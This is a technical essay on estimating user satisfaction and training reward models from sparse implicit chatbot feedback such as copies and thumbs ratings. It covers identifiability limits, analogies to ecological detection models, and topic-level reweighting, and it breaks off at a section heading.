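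1. Add the probabilities of the positive-active and positive-passive groups. The sum is the probability that the user was satisfied, given what the log recorded.
2. Average this sum over what the log might have recorded for the same prompt and response. By the law of total probability, the result is p, the true probability of satisfaction.
3. The loss is linear in the target w, so its average is the same loss with p in place of w. This is also the average of the ideal loss.

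Suppose 100 users see an answer whose true values are p = 0.7 and t = 0.4. On average, 28 of them copy it and get a target of 1. The other 72 get 0.583 each, or 42 in total. The targets add up to 70, the number of satisfied users, whereas the naive method's targets would add up to 28.

The theorem's condition is very strong because it assumes knowledge equivalent to what the reward model is supposed to learn. Since f = p × t, the true target for a silent case equals (p − f)/(1 − f), and one can estimate f accurately from a large enough log. Anyone who knew the true target could therefore solve for p without training a reward model.

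In practice the group probabilities come from the networks' estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose that for the same answer the networks estimate p = 0.4 and t = 0.7, when the true values are p = 0.7 and t = 0.4. The product is still 0.28, so they predict the copy rate correctly. But the target for a silent user is now 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.72 = 0.167, and the 72 silent users contribute 12 instead of 42. Together with the 28 users who copied, the targets add up to 40 out of 100. This matches the wrong estimate of 0.4, so on average the updates cancel and the error persists. Bekker and colleagues warned in 2018 that an expected loss of this form, which relies on the model's own predictions, is a biased estimate of the true loss.

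Lin and colleagues try to close the gap with a further lemma that training pushes the group probabilities towards the true ones. They concede that random batches or imperfect networks may keep training from reaching the true values. A more basic problem is that their proof requires the bound to reach its maximum only at the true probabilities, but the swapped pair above reaches the same maximum. The theorem is correct about the loss, but it does not guarantee that fitting will find the right groups. Whether the log can determine p and t at all is a separate question.

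### Choices that affect the fit

Wang and colleagues hold the group probabilities fixed within each step, or "stop their gradients", to keep learning stable. This also prevents training from reducing the loss by moving the target instead of improving the estimate. In the worked example with a silent user, raising p from 0.7 to 0.75 also raises the target from 0.583 to 0.643, and the loss falls from 0.71 to 0.68. If gradients could flow through the target, the user's silence would therefore increase the estimated satisfaction. At the extreme, as Bekker and colleagues point out, a model that predicts a positive for every case has an expected loss of zero. The direct version doesn't need this precaution because it has no targets.

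ImplicitRM adds a small smoothing constant ε to each numerator in the group formulas and 3ε to the denominator, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Lin and colleagues include the constant to avoid numerical problems when p and t are both close to 1 and the denominator is close to zero. They also interpret it as a Dirichlet prior, which here means a mild assumption that the three silent groups are equally likely.

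Wang and colleagues report no value for ε, and one that is too large can distort the targets when feedback is rare. If p = 0.6 and t = 0.001, which is roughly as rare as the Love reactions in Han and colleagues' data, the negative-active probability of a silent case should be 0.0004. With ε = 0.01 it becomes 0.0101, and the average target for t rises to about 0.011, more than ten times the true value. In the 0.7 and 0.4 example, the same ε would have little effect, moving the target for p only from 0.583 to 0.573. A safe ε is far smaller than the smallest group probability the team expects. A value around one in a million would have been harmless in both cases.

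The two losses are symmetric, so the networks' design and starting weights matter. If both networks have the same design, take the same embedding as input and start from the same weights, they will receive identical updates and remain identical. For the answer with a copy rate of 0.28, both would output 0.53, the square root of that rate, if they fitted the log perfectly. Different random starting weights make the networks differ, but nothing in the losses makes one the preference network and the other the propensity network.

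Earlier methods treat the two parts differently. Lin and colleagues advise making the exposure network different from the preference network and building prior knowledge about exposure into it. Their simplest version has a single exposure parameter per item, and a richer one pulls the estimates towards each item's popularity. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* lets the propensity depend only on a known subset of the attributes. ImplicitRM has no comparable restriction.

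Bekker and colleagues also start the two models differently. They first train the classifier by treating unlabelled cases as negatives, rebalancing the data so that the few positives carry enough weight. They then use its predictions to start the propensity model. Because the likelihood can stop improving while the propensity model is still changing, they train until both have settled. ImplicitRM instead trains for at most 600 epochs (passes through the data) and stops early after 30 epochs without improvement.

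They also recommend keeping the fitted propensities and retraining the classifier with a different loss when positives and negatives overlap, as they do whenever users disagree about the same answer. Under that loss, a copied answer with t = 0.4 stands for 1/0.4 = 2.5 satisfied users, so it counts as 2.5 positives and −1.5 negatives, while each silent case counts as one negative. For the 100 users above, this gives 70 positives and 72 − 42 = 30 negatives, which is correct. The loss can't correct a wrong t, but it is unbiased if t is right, whatever the current estimate of p. ImplicitRM's theorem requires a stronger condition.

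Wang and colleagues tested how the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affects results on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses from which they simulated a log. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's scores explain. The best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the smallest of the five plotted in an earlier version of their paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* (2026). The largest was 5 × 10⁻⁴. A rate below 5 × 10⁻⁶ might do better. The range they give for tuning their models is 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, so a team that copied it would miss the best rate, which is 20 times smaller than the lower end.

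They explain the result by saying that small updates let the algorithm estimate the group probabilities more often and more finely. This is doubtful, because the algorithm recomputes those probabilities at every step whatever the learning rate, and they are exactly up to date when it uses them. Large steps may instead make training noisier or lead the networks to overfit, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

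They tried batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 cases, and R² rose up to 256 and then levelled off. Across the ten settings of learning rate and batch size, ImplicitRM scored highest of five methods in nine and second in the other, so its lead on this dataset doesn't depend on a single setting. But the plateau at 256 is unlikely to carry over to a production log with sparse feedback. Even in their sparsest simulation, one in ten satisfied cases produced feedback. If one message in 1,000 gets a reaction, more than three quarters of batches of 256 will contain no positive case.

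A team with such a log can use much larger batches or discard some of the silent cases. Discarding them changes f, and therefore p × t, unless the remaining ones are given extra weight. For example, raising the share of positives from 0.1% to 10% means keeping only 9 of every 999 silent cases, so each of the 9 should count 111 times in both losses.

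## What the log cannot determine, and what can supply it

Fitting adjusts p and t until their product predicts copies, and many different pairs have the same product. Suppose 100 users see an answer and 30 copy it. Three accounts of the other 70 users fit the log equally well:

| p | t | Copied | Satisfied but silent | Dissatisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
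| 0.3 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

From here on, t means the propensity among satisfied users, so f = p × t whether or not preference and action are independent. Since t can't exceed 1, p can't be lower than f, and the log is consistent with any value of p from f to 1. In this example, f is 0.3, so p could be anything from 0.3 to 1. For a reaction that one message in 1,000 receives, the range is 0.001 to 1. More data would make the estimate of f more precise but would not narrow the range.

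A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it under the stated assumptions. Without further assumptions, f is identifiable, but p and the order of two answers are not. In the earlier example, A had a copy rate of 0.18 and C had 0.30, so p lies between 0.18 and 1 for A and between 0.30 and 1 for C, and either could be the better answer.

### Where the fitting stops

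The group probabilities may seem to get round this, because they give every silent case a definite target. A calculation that Wang and colleagues don't give shows what happens when p and t are free to take any value for an answer, each round moves them all the way to their average targets, and there is no smoothing constant. A copied case has a target of 1 and a silent case has a target of p(1 − t)/(1 − pt), so

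new p = f + (1 − f) × p(1 − t)/(1 − pt)

The formula for t is the same with p and t exchanged. Subtracting each from 1 gives

1 − new p = (1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − pt)

1 − new t = (1 − t) × (1 − f)/(1 − pt)

Each round multiplies 1 − p and 1 − t by the same factor. If pt is greater than f, the factor is greater than 1 and both estimates fall. If pt is less than f, both rise. If pt equals f, the factor is exactly 1 and nothing moves, so every pair whose product is f is a fixed point. And because the factor is common to both, the ratio (1 − p)/(1 − t) never changes from its starting value. With f = 0.30:

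| Starting p and t | (1 − p)/(1 − t) | Final p | Final t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Fitting the data moved each pair only a short way, to a nearby point where the product is 0.30, so the starting values largely determined where each pair ended. ImplicitRM's small gradient steps don't preserve the ratio exactly, but they also stop wherever pt = f, and from 0.8 and 0.4 they end at almost the same values. The expectation-maximisation method of Bekker and colleagues, which trains t on satisfied cases only, reaches p = 0.79 from that start in one full round and stays there.

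### How a model settles on an answer anyway

A real network can't fit p and t separately for each answer, because it uses the same weights for all of them. This limits the pairs it can produce, sometimes to very few. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if p and t are both logistic functions of the features, f determines the two functions but not which is p and which is t. (A logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.) To tell them apart, they assume that the coefficients of p are larger in total than those of t. In a log of copies, this would mean that satisfaction depends more strongly on the features than copying does, which the log can't confirm.

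The assumed shape of the curve also determines the level. Suppose copy rates rise with the quality of an answer and flatten out at 0.5. A logistic p has to approach 1 for the best answers, so fitting a logistic model gives t = 0.5. But if half of the users want something that no answer can give them, p levels off at 0.5 and t is 1. Both cases would produce the same log. ImplicitRM's networks can fit either shape, so the theorem about logistic functions doesn't cover them.

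Using the same features for both networks can give worse results than not correcting for selection bias. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, simulated 4,000 patients, half of whom would develop a condition. Half of those were diagnosed only after the study ended, so the data contained no label for them. Two features determined who would develop the condition, and two others determined how soon. They fitted the method of Bekker and colleagues, giving both of its models all four features, and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5. The method averaged 0.57, while a plain logistic regression that treated every undiagnosed patient as healthy got 0.81.

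The joint model beat the naive one in one of thirteen simulated settings. In one setting it scored 0.24, which means it mostly ranked the patients backwards. Weng and Engelhard attribute this to the propensity model learning the easier pattern first, which is often the outcome's pattern. ImplicitRM also gives both networks the same input. The embeddings from an older reward model may steer the p network towards preference, but that information comes from the older model's annotators, not from the log.

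Smoothing can also determine which solution training reaches. With the constant ε in ImplicitRM's formulas and free p and t, the equations above have only one fixed point, where p and t are equal and close to √f. For f = 0.30, that is 0.55, whether the truth is p = 0.9 with t = 0.33 or the reverse. With ε = 0.01, full updates reach the fixed point in about a hundred rounds. With ε at one in a million, they would need hundreds of thousands, so training would normally stop first. In either case, √f can't correct a ranking, because it puts answers in the same order as f.

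Predicting √f can still look like a successful correction. In an invented simulation, half of the answers satisfy everyone, the other half satisfy nobody, and half of all satisfied users copy the answer. Predicting f gives 0.5 for the good answers and 0 for the bad ones, and explains 50% of the variation in true satisfaction (R² = 0.5). Predicting √f gives 0.71 and 0, and R² rises to 0.83, even though √f contains no information that f lacks. Wang and colleagues report that R² rises from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answers with safety labels. A gain of this size, in a simulation where t is constant, is poor evidence that ImplicitRM can separate p from t, though it doesn't show that the method learned √f.

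A better check is to simulate logs in which p and t vary separately and see which quantities the fitting recovers. Ecologists do this for models with the same structure. *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (2025) recommends plotting estimates against true values, first for each probability and then for their product. If the estimates of the product fall on the diagonal and those of the separate probabilities don't, the data determine only the product. For ImplicitRM, a team should also repeat the fit from many random starts. If the runs predict copies equally well but give different values of p, the log doesn't separate p from t. Similar values of p wouldn't prove the opposite, since they could result from the design the runs share.

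### Identification results for positive-unlabelled data

Bekker and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that t depends on fewer attributes than p does. If t depends only on topic and device, for example, it is the same for all cases that share a topic and device.

Even if t is constant, the log doesn't determine the level of p. If copy rates in one stratum run from 0.05 to 0.45, t could be anything from 0.45 to 1. Researchers therefore add an assumption about the positive cases. The most convenient one here is that some recognisable kind of answer satisfies everyone, so the highest copy rate in the stratum equals t. This assumption may be reasonable for simple factual questions but is hard to believe for open conversation. If the best answers satisfy only 90% of users, every estimate of p in the stratum will be 11% too high.

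Bekker and colleagues tested their method on eight datasets, to which they added artificial attributes that controlled the labelling. They specified these attributes when running the method. On seven of the datasets, the mean squared error of the estimated propensities was below 0.1. Guessing 0.5 for every case would also have met that threshold, because the true propensities lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so the error could not have exceeded 0.09. Their report that many of the errors were close to zero is more persuasive, but a team with a real log would have to identify the right attributes itself.

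Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, ask when a log determines t if no one restricts the features. They prove that three of the standard assumptions in the field are not enough, including the existence of a region where every case is positive. Assuming that better answers always get more feedback doesn't help either. For any whole number N above 1, the pair

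p = f^(1/N) and t = f^((N − 1)/N)

satisfies that assumption and reproduces f. At f = 0.30, N = 2 gives p = 0.55 and N = 10 gives p = 0.89.

They find two situations in which the log does determine t. In the first, the features fully determine whether a case is positive. Every answer that anyone copies must then have p = 1, so t = f. This assumption suits photographs, where a dog is either in the picture or not, but not answers that users disagree about. Under it, an answer that only 2% of users copy would count as satisfying everybody.

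The second situation requires that t be proportional to p and that p reach 1 somewhere. Then f = k × p², where k is the highest feedback rate in the data. If k is 0.45, an answer with a copy rate of 0.20 has p = √(0.20/0.45) = 0.67. Delighted users seem more likely to act, so this is a plausible rough model of feedback. But it always ranks answers by p in the same order as by f, so it can improve an estimate of overall satisfaction but cannot correct the order of two answers.

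Choosing the wrong assumption can greatly increase the error in t. Gerych and colleagues simulated labels on a set of photographs. When propensities were arbitrary, the mean error in t was 0.13 for the method that assumes certainty and 0.31 for the proportional method. When propensities were proportional to p, the errors were 0.10 for the certainty method and 0.09 for the proportional method. A team that looked only at a log of copies could not tell which case applied.

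### Repeated showings, and the animals that surveys miss

A silent satisfied user is much like an animal that ecologists miss in a survey. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie et al., 2002) points out that surveyors who see no animal at a site can't conclude that the species is absent. The site's unknown occupancy corresponds to Y*, and the probability that surveyors detect the species at an occupied site corresponds to t. Occupancy models usually separate the two with repeated visits. If surveyors find the animal at a site once, the site must be occupied, and the later visits show how often they miss it.

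A product could do the same by showing users an answer twice, for example when they reopen a conversation. Suppose 30% copy it the first time and 15% copy it both times. Then

p × t = 0.30 and p × t² = 0.15

Dividing the second by the first gives t = 0.5, so p = 0.6. In effect, the users who copied at the first showing are known to be satisfied, and half of them copied again.

The estimate requires that preference stay the same between showings, that a satisfied user's two decisions be independent, and that all satisfied users share the same t. The following invented cases all have p = 0.6 and a copy rate of 0.30 at each showing, but they break different requirements:

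| Behaviour | Copied both times | Estimated p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requirements hold | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Half of satisfied users always copy, half never do | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Users seldom copy what they already have | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Satisfaction at the second showing is unrelated to the first | 0.09 | 1.0 |

Chatbot users almost certainly differ in their habits, as in the second row. If this is the only problem, the estimate can't be higher than the true p, so repeated showings still raise the lower limit from f to something closer to p. The third row is more troublesome because people who have pasted an answer into a document have little reason to copy it again.

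In the last row, the second showing adds no information. *N_c-mixture occupancy model* (2023) proves the equivalent result for animals. If no individuals remain at a site from one visit to the next, the data determine only the product of abundance and detection. For the same reason, showing the answer to a second user cannot replace showing it twice to the same user, because the second user's opinion of it is independent of the first's.

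Repetition can also change behaviour. In *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians*, the chance of detecting one species fell from 0.80 on the first survey to 0.67 on the fifth, and the chance of detecting another fell from 0.85 to 0.77. A user who keeps seeing the same answer may likewise stop paying attention to it.

Accidental copies can also bias the estimate of p. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, warn that even low rates of false detection can severely bias estimates of occupancy. In the earlier example of conversational answers, p was 0.6, t was 0.1 and 2% of dissatisfied users copied by accident. With two independent showings, the probability of a copy would be 0.068 at any one showing and 0.0062 at both, and a team would estimate p as 0.75 instead of 0.6.

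### Separate features for satisfaction and action

Ecologists don't always visit a site more than once. In *Dealing with detection error in site occupancy surveys*, Lele, Moreno and Bayne (2012) proposed a method that needs only one visit per site, provided that researchers have measured features that affect occupancy and features that affect detection. This could make historical surveys usable. A team with an ordinary log wants to do something similar.

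Knape and Korner-Nievergelt showed in 2015 that for some detection curves, such as the scaled logistic, an S-shape that levels off at an unknown ceiling below 1, a single visit gives relative abundance but not absolute abundance. Sólymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, accept the mathematics and state the missing condition. Loosely, at least one feature must be continuous, and the logarithm of the detection curve must be non-linear in a way that involves every parameter. The features for occupancy and detection also mustn't overlap completely, or nobody can tell which curve is which. Sólymos and Lele reply that every statistical method fails under some conditions and that unknown ceilings are rare in practice.

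For chatbots, the critics have the stronger case. If 40% of a product's users never copy anything, its propensity cannot exceed 0.6, and such a product is not unusual. Sólymos and Lele concede that separating the two probabilities from single-visit yes-or-no data is extremely difficult, and that the samples may have to be very large when the curve bends only slightly.

Separate features are still valuable without any assumption about curves, as long as the team asks for less. Suppose satisfaction depends only on the answer and copying depends only on the device:

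| | Desktop copy rate | Phone copy rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Answer 2 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The ratio between the answers is 5 to 3 on both devices, so answer 1 satisfies 1.67 times as many users as answer 2. The ratio between the devices is 3 to 1, which gives their relative propensities. Multiplying every p by a number and dividing every t by it would leave the table unchanged, so p is known only up to scale. For answer 1, p could be anything from 0.45 to 1. The relative values of p are enough for GRPO, which is unaffected by a common scale.

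This correction helps when different answers reach different mixtures of devices. If answer 1 went mostly to phones and answer 2 mostly to desktops, the overall copy rates could easily put answer 2 first. Weng and Engelhard's simulation shows how much the right restriction can achieve. When they gave the propensity model only the two features that controlled the timing of diagnosis, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.90, the same as for a model trained on the true labels. (AUC measures only ranking, so an error in scale wouldn't have lowered it.)

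The propensities that do the most harm depend on the response itself. Length and the presence of code affect copying, but they surely affect satisfaction too. Once p may depend on every feature that t depends on, each stratum has its own unknown scale instead of sharing a single one. Of the earlier answers A to D, A and B are prose and C and D are code snippets. The copy rates rank the answers correctly within each pair, but the log provides no way to compare the pairs, because a low propensity for prose and low satisfaction with prose have the same effect on copy rates.

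Assuming that the best answer in each stratum satisfies everyone doesn't fix the comparison. It sets p to 1 for A, 0.78 for B, 1 for C and 0.6 for D, when the true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A and C now tie, which is better than C being far ahead, but C still wrongly ranks above B. So this remedy works best for features such as the device or the page layout, and even then a team has to argue that phone users aren't harder to please.

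### A randomised copy button

The team can create a feature that affects only copying. It could show a large copy button to a random half of users and a small one to the rest, so that the two groups have the same p on average. If the copy rates are 0.30 and 0.20, the large button makes satisfied users 1.5 times as likely to copy. (Click models for search results make similar use of changes in position.)

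But p cancels out of the ratio, so the experiment reveals only relative propensities. For example, p = 0.6 with t = 0.5 and 0.33 fits the results as well as p = 0.3 with t = 1 and 0.67. Sólymos and Lele note the same property in wildlife data, where the product gives ratios of detection directly. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* advises researchers who count alien species to estimate only relative abundance, because a few easily detected animals can produce the same counts as many that are hard to detect.

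The experiment raises the lower limit for p from 0.20 to 0.30, the copy rate with the more effective button. If every satisfied user acted, t would be 1 and f would equal p. In practice, the closest approximation is to ask users directly.

### Ratings from a random sample

If a team picks cases at random and obtains a rating for each one, the share of satisfied users estimates p without any model of copying, and the fraction of those satisfied users who copied the answer estimates t. If 600 of 1,000 raters are satisfied and 300 of those 600 had copied the answer, the estimates are 0.6 for p and 0.5 for t, each with a standard error of about 0.02. Before asking for a rating, the team should record whether the user has copied the answer, because the request may prompt the user to copy it.

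When feedback is rare, taking f from the full log estimates t much more accurately. If one message in 1,000 gets a reaction, a sample of 10,000 ratings will contain about ten reactions, too few to estimate t to within 30%. Dividing the log's rate of 0.001 by a p of 0.6 estimated from the ratings gives t = 0.0017, with an error of about 1%.

The team can also use the ratings directly in the fitting. A rated case has a known Y*, so its target for p is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. For satisfied users, the target for t is 1 if they copied and 0 if they didn't. Cases with unsatisfied users provide no information about t, so that loss omits them. Every point on the curve p × t = f fits the log equally well, so even a few hundred ratings can determine where on the curve the average answer lies. Correcting individual answers takes more ratings, because the team needs satisfied raters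 for every kind of response whose propensity might differ. With 200 satisfied raters for prose and 200 for snippets, it could easily distinguish a t of 0.2 from one of 0.6.

Non-response is the main weakness of asking users for ratings, since people who ignore the request may also be the people who never copy. Suppose the team asks 1,000 users, 700 reply, and 420 of those are satisfied. The usual estimate of p is 420/700 = 0.6, but p would be 0.42 if all 300 who didn't reply were dissatisfied and 0.72 if they were all satisfied. If the log shows that 45 of the 300 copied the answer, they must have been satisfied, and the lower limit rises to 0.465. The resulting range is much narrower than the range of 0.3 to 1 from a log with f = 0.3.

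A product can make the rating compulsory by withholding the next answer until the user gives one. Some users will leave, and others will press whichever button is nearest. If a fifth of those who rate press at random, a true p of 0.8 is measured as 0.74, which is a smaller error than non-response can cause. Compulsory ratings annoy people, but the team needs to ask only a tiny fraction of users.

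The sample also has to cover the parts of the product where feedback is scarce. In *Ecological and genetic basis of metapopulation persistence of the Glanville fritillary butterfly*, control visits showed that the main survey had missed 29 of 200 occupied habitat patches. But the surveyors made those visits only in patch networks where the main survey had already found some caterpillars, so the 14.5% miss rate may not apply elsewhere. Similarly, a team that collects ratings only in conversations with at least one copy would learn little about users who never act.

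Without ratings, a team can use a prior for response rates, as some methods for correcting average scores by topic do, but then the prior largely determines the result.

### Cases known to be satisfactory

A team can estimate t by taking answers it already knows satisfied their users and measuring the share that those users copied. Candidates include answers that the user wrote had solved the problem, and code that passed the user's own tests. If users copied 80 of 200 such answers, the estimate of t is 0.4 for answers of that kind, and a copy rate of 0.30 implies p = 0.75.

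The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the known cases resemble the rest. Users who write to say that an answer worked are probably also more likely to copy it than other satisfied users. If their propensity to copy is 0.7 and the average among all satisfied users is 0.4, the team will estimate p as 0.43 instead of 0.75.

Ecologists have used artificial animals to address this problem. For a survey of the Great Indian Bustard, a critically endangered bird, researchers put out 30 life-size dummies and estimated the chance of detecting one at 0.13. *Testing performance of large-scale surveys in determining trends* reports estimates of 0.25 and 0.52 for live birds in two earlier surveys in another state. The difference may be due to the place, the observers, or the fact that dummies don't move, and we can't tell which from these figures. Similarly, if a team writes excellent answers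 to its own test questions and measures how often people copy them, that rate may differ from the rate for excellent answers in ordinary use.

We can also estimate e, the rate of accidental or hostile copying, from how often users copied answers they certainly disliked. Neither the basic model nor repeated showings can provide this estimate.

### Reporting results across plausible values of t

None of these remedies gives an exact t for every response, so a team should report how its conclusions depend on t. Suppose users copied 30% of an old model's answers and 36% of a new model's, and the evidence suggests that t is between 0.4 and 0.6:

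| t, old model | t, new model | p, old model | p, new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

As long as both models have the same t, the new one is better by a factor of 1.2, whatever t is. The conclusion reverses if the new model's answers are more than 1.2 times as likely to prompt a copy from a satisfied user, which could easily happen if they are longer. This critical ratio is more informative than any single corrected score. A team can produce such a report in five steps:

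1. Estimate f for each group or model, with its margin of error, and state that p may lie anywhere from f to 1 without further evidence.
2. Choose the lowest and highest plausible t for each, and name the evidence, whether it is ratings, repeated showings, known cases or judgement. Discard any t lower than f, because p would exceed 1.
3. Calculate p = f/t at both ends of the range, first with the same t for everything under comparison.
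4. Let t differ, find the ratio of propensities at which the conclusion reverses, and say whether a ratio that large is plausible.
5. Retrain the reward model under several fixed assumptions about t, for example that it is constant, that it doubles for answers with code, and that it rises with length. Report what share of answer pairs change order.

The last step matters most for training, which depends on the order of answers to the same prompt.

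The trial values should differ by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. If the true value of t is t₀ and the team divides by t₁, its estimate of p will be t₀/t₁ times the correct value. An error of 0.05 therefore makes the estimate 11% too high if the team assumes 0.45 instead of 0.50, but six times the correct value if it assumes 0.01 instead of 0.06. *PUe* (2026) also warns that the bias can become large when a wrong propensity is close to 0. For rare reactions, a team might try a quarter, half, double and four times its best estimate of t, and should expect the range of p to remain wide until it has collected some ratings.

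## Correcting an average satisfaction score by topic

Many teams only want to know what share of their model's answers satisfy users, which doesn't require a corrected score for every response. Morandi and Viswanathan's method, published in May 2026, estimates this share from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which record some dissatisfaction as well as some satisfaction. It sorts prompts into topics, estimates satisfaction within each one, and averages the estimates, weighting each topic by how common it is.

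### What thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contain

Very few users press either button. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%.

The ratings can also be misleading. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed ratings of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Users gave 51,338 thumbs-up and 55,798 thumbs-down, so 48% of the ratings were positive. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of the bot's messages called 83% of them good.

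Selection explains only part of that gap, because the crowdworkers also approved of many messages that users had disliked. Combining the crowdworkers' judgments with the number of messages in each category implies that 68% of rated messages and 82.5% of unrated ones were good. So roughly 14 points of the gap come from which messages users chose to rate, and roughly 20 come from disagreement between users and crowdworkers about the same messages.

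Let t be the propensity of satisfied users to rate an answer, as before, and d the propensity of dissatisfied users. If people press the button that matches their opinion,

thumbs-up rate = p × t

thumbs-down rate = (1 − p) × d

These two equations have three unknowns. The thumbs-down ratings still narrow the possible range of p, since those users were certainly dissatisfied. If 4% of answers get a thumbs-up and 6% get a thumbs-down, p lies between 0.04 and 0.94.

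In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) derive the same range for election polls. One of their examples is a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024, in which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski's formula, which assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, gives 49 points. Polling more people at the same response rate would reduce the published margin but not the 49-point one.

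More data doesn't remove the bias in chatbot feedback either. Nam and colleagues also looked for praise or annoyance in developers' next messages, and found one or the other in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had ratings. But negative turns outnumbered positive ones by seven to one, perhaps because developers have to complain to get a better answer but don't have to say thank you for a good one. Nam and colleagues sensibly recommend using this signal to find instructive conversations, not as a complete measure of satisfaction.

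### Reweighting topics by their true frequency

Pollsters correct for uneven response by post-stratification. They divide the population into cells, such as age groups, average the answers in each cell, and weight each average by the cell's share of the population, which they need a census or voter file to find. Morandi and Viswanathan use topics as cells. A pretrained model turns each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, a method called UMAP compresses the list to five, and a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds regions where prompts are densely packed. Each dense region is a topic. A chatbot's log contains every prompt, rated or not, so the team can count each topic's share directly.

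In an invented example, a chatbot answers 10,000 questions on two topics, and users are much more likely to rate answers about travel:

| | Coding | Travel | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied users | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Users who rate | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 128 | 80 | 208 |
| Thumbs-down | 32 | 120 | 152 |
| Positive share of ratings | 80% | 40% | 58% |

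The ratings average 58% because more than half of them concern travel, which makes up only a fifth of the questions. Weighting the topics by their true frequency gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, the correct average.

Now suppose that, within each topic, dissatisfied users are four times as likely as satisfied ones to rate an answer:

| | Coding | Travel | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | 128 | 80 | 208 |
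| Thumbs-down | 128 | 480 | 608 |
| Positive share of ratings | 50% | 14% | 25% |

Reweighting raises the estimate from 25% to 43%, still far below the correct average of 72%. The positive shares within the topics, 50% and 14%, are wrong, and no weighted average of them can exceed 50%.

*Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) states the assumption that everyone within a cell has the same relative chance of selection, which fails here. Pollsters have the same problem. The Cooperative Election Study selects respondents to match the population on known characteristics, but *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found non-response bias in its 2024 figures even after allowing for dishonest answers. People who match on those characteristics can still differ in whether they answer and how they vote.

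Smaller topics help only if they separate users who differ in both satisfaction and willingness to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest varying the size of the clusters and treating a large change in the estimate as a warning. This check is worth doing, but a stable estimate is weak evidence that the bias is gone. If a team split coding into Python and Java, and dissatisfied users were still four times as likely as satisfied users to rate within each topic, the estimate would stay at 43%.

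What the team lacks is the ratio k = d/t. If it knew k, it could correct each topic with

p = k × thumbs-up / (k × thumbs-up + thumbs-down)

With k = 4, this gives 512/(512 + 128) = 80% for coding and 320/(320 + 480) = 40% for travel. The calculation doesn't require separate values for t and d.

### Partial pooling for topics with few ratings

The developers' 200 ratings would average about 11 per topic if they were spread over 18 topics. A topic with only three ratings, all thumbs-up, would score 100%, but three ratings are too few to trust that score. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) notes that simple post-stratification also works poorly when cells are empty, and that analysts usually merge cells or ignore combinations of characteristics.

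Morandi and Viswanathan use a hierarchical Bayesian model instead. Their basic version has two parts for each topic:

- The number of rated answers depends on the number of answers and the topic's response rate.
- The number of thumbs-up depends on the number of rated answers and the topic's satisfaction rate.

The model treats the topics' satisfaction rates as draws from one common distribution, whose shape it estimates from all the topics together. It does the same for the response rates. This pulls the estimate for a topic with few ratings towards the average, which is called partial pooling. Suppose the average is 60% and the common distribution counts for as much as ten ratings. A topic with three thumbs-up out of three gets an estimate of (6 + 3)/(10 + 3) = 69%. One with 240 out of 300 gets (6 + 240)/(10 + 300) = 79%, close to its raw 80%.

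The software estimates uncertainty by drawing thousands of plausible sets of rates and computing the topic-weighted average for each. The middle 95% of those averages form the uncertainty interval. Running time depends on the number of topics, not the number of answers, and a fit with 18 topics takes about 35 seconds on a laptop.

Election analysts use a more general form, multilevel regression and post-stratification, which predicts the outcome from several characteristics at once. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) finds it especially effective for online samples, where many cells (combinations of characteristics) contain few people, but stresses that the characteristics must be strongly related to the outcome. Pooling reduces noise but does not remove bias within topics. If dissatisfied users rate more often in every topic, the model pulls its estimates for topics with few ratings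 towards an average that is also too low.

### The UltraFeedback simulation

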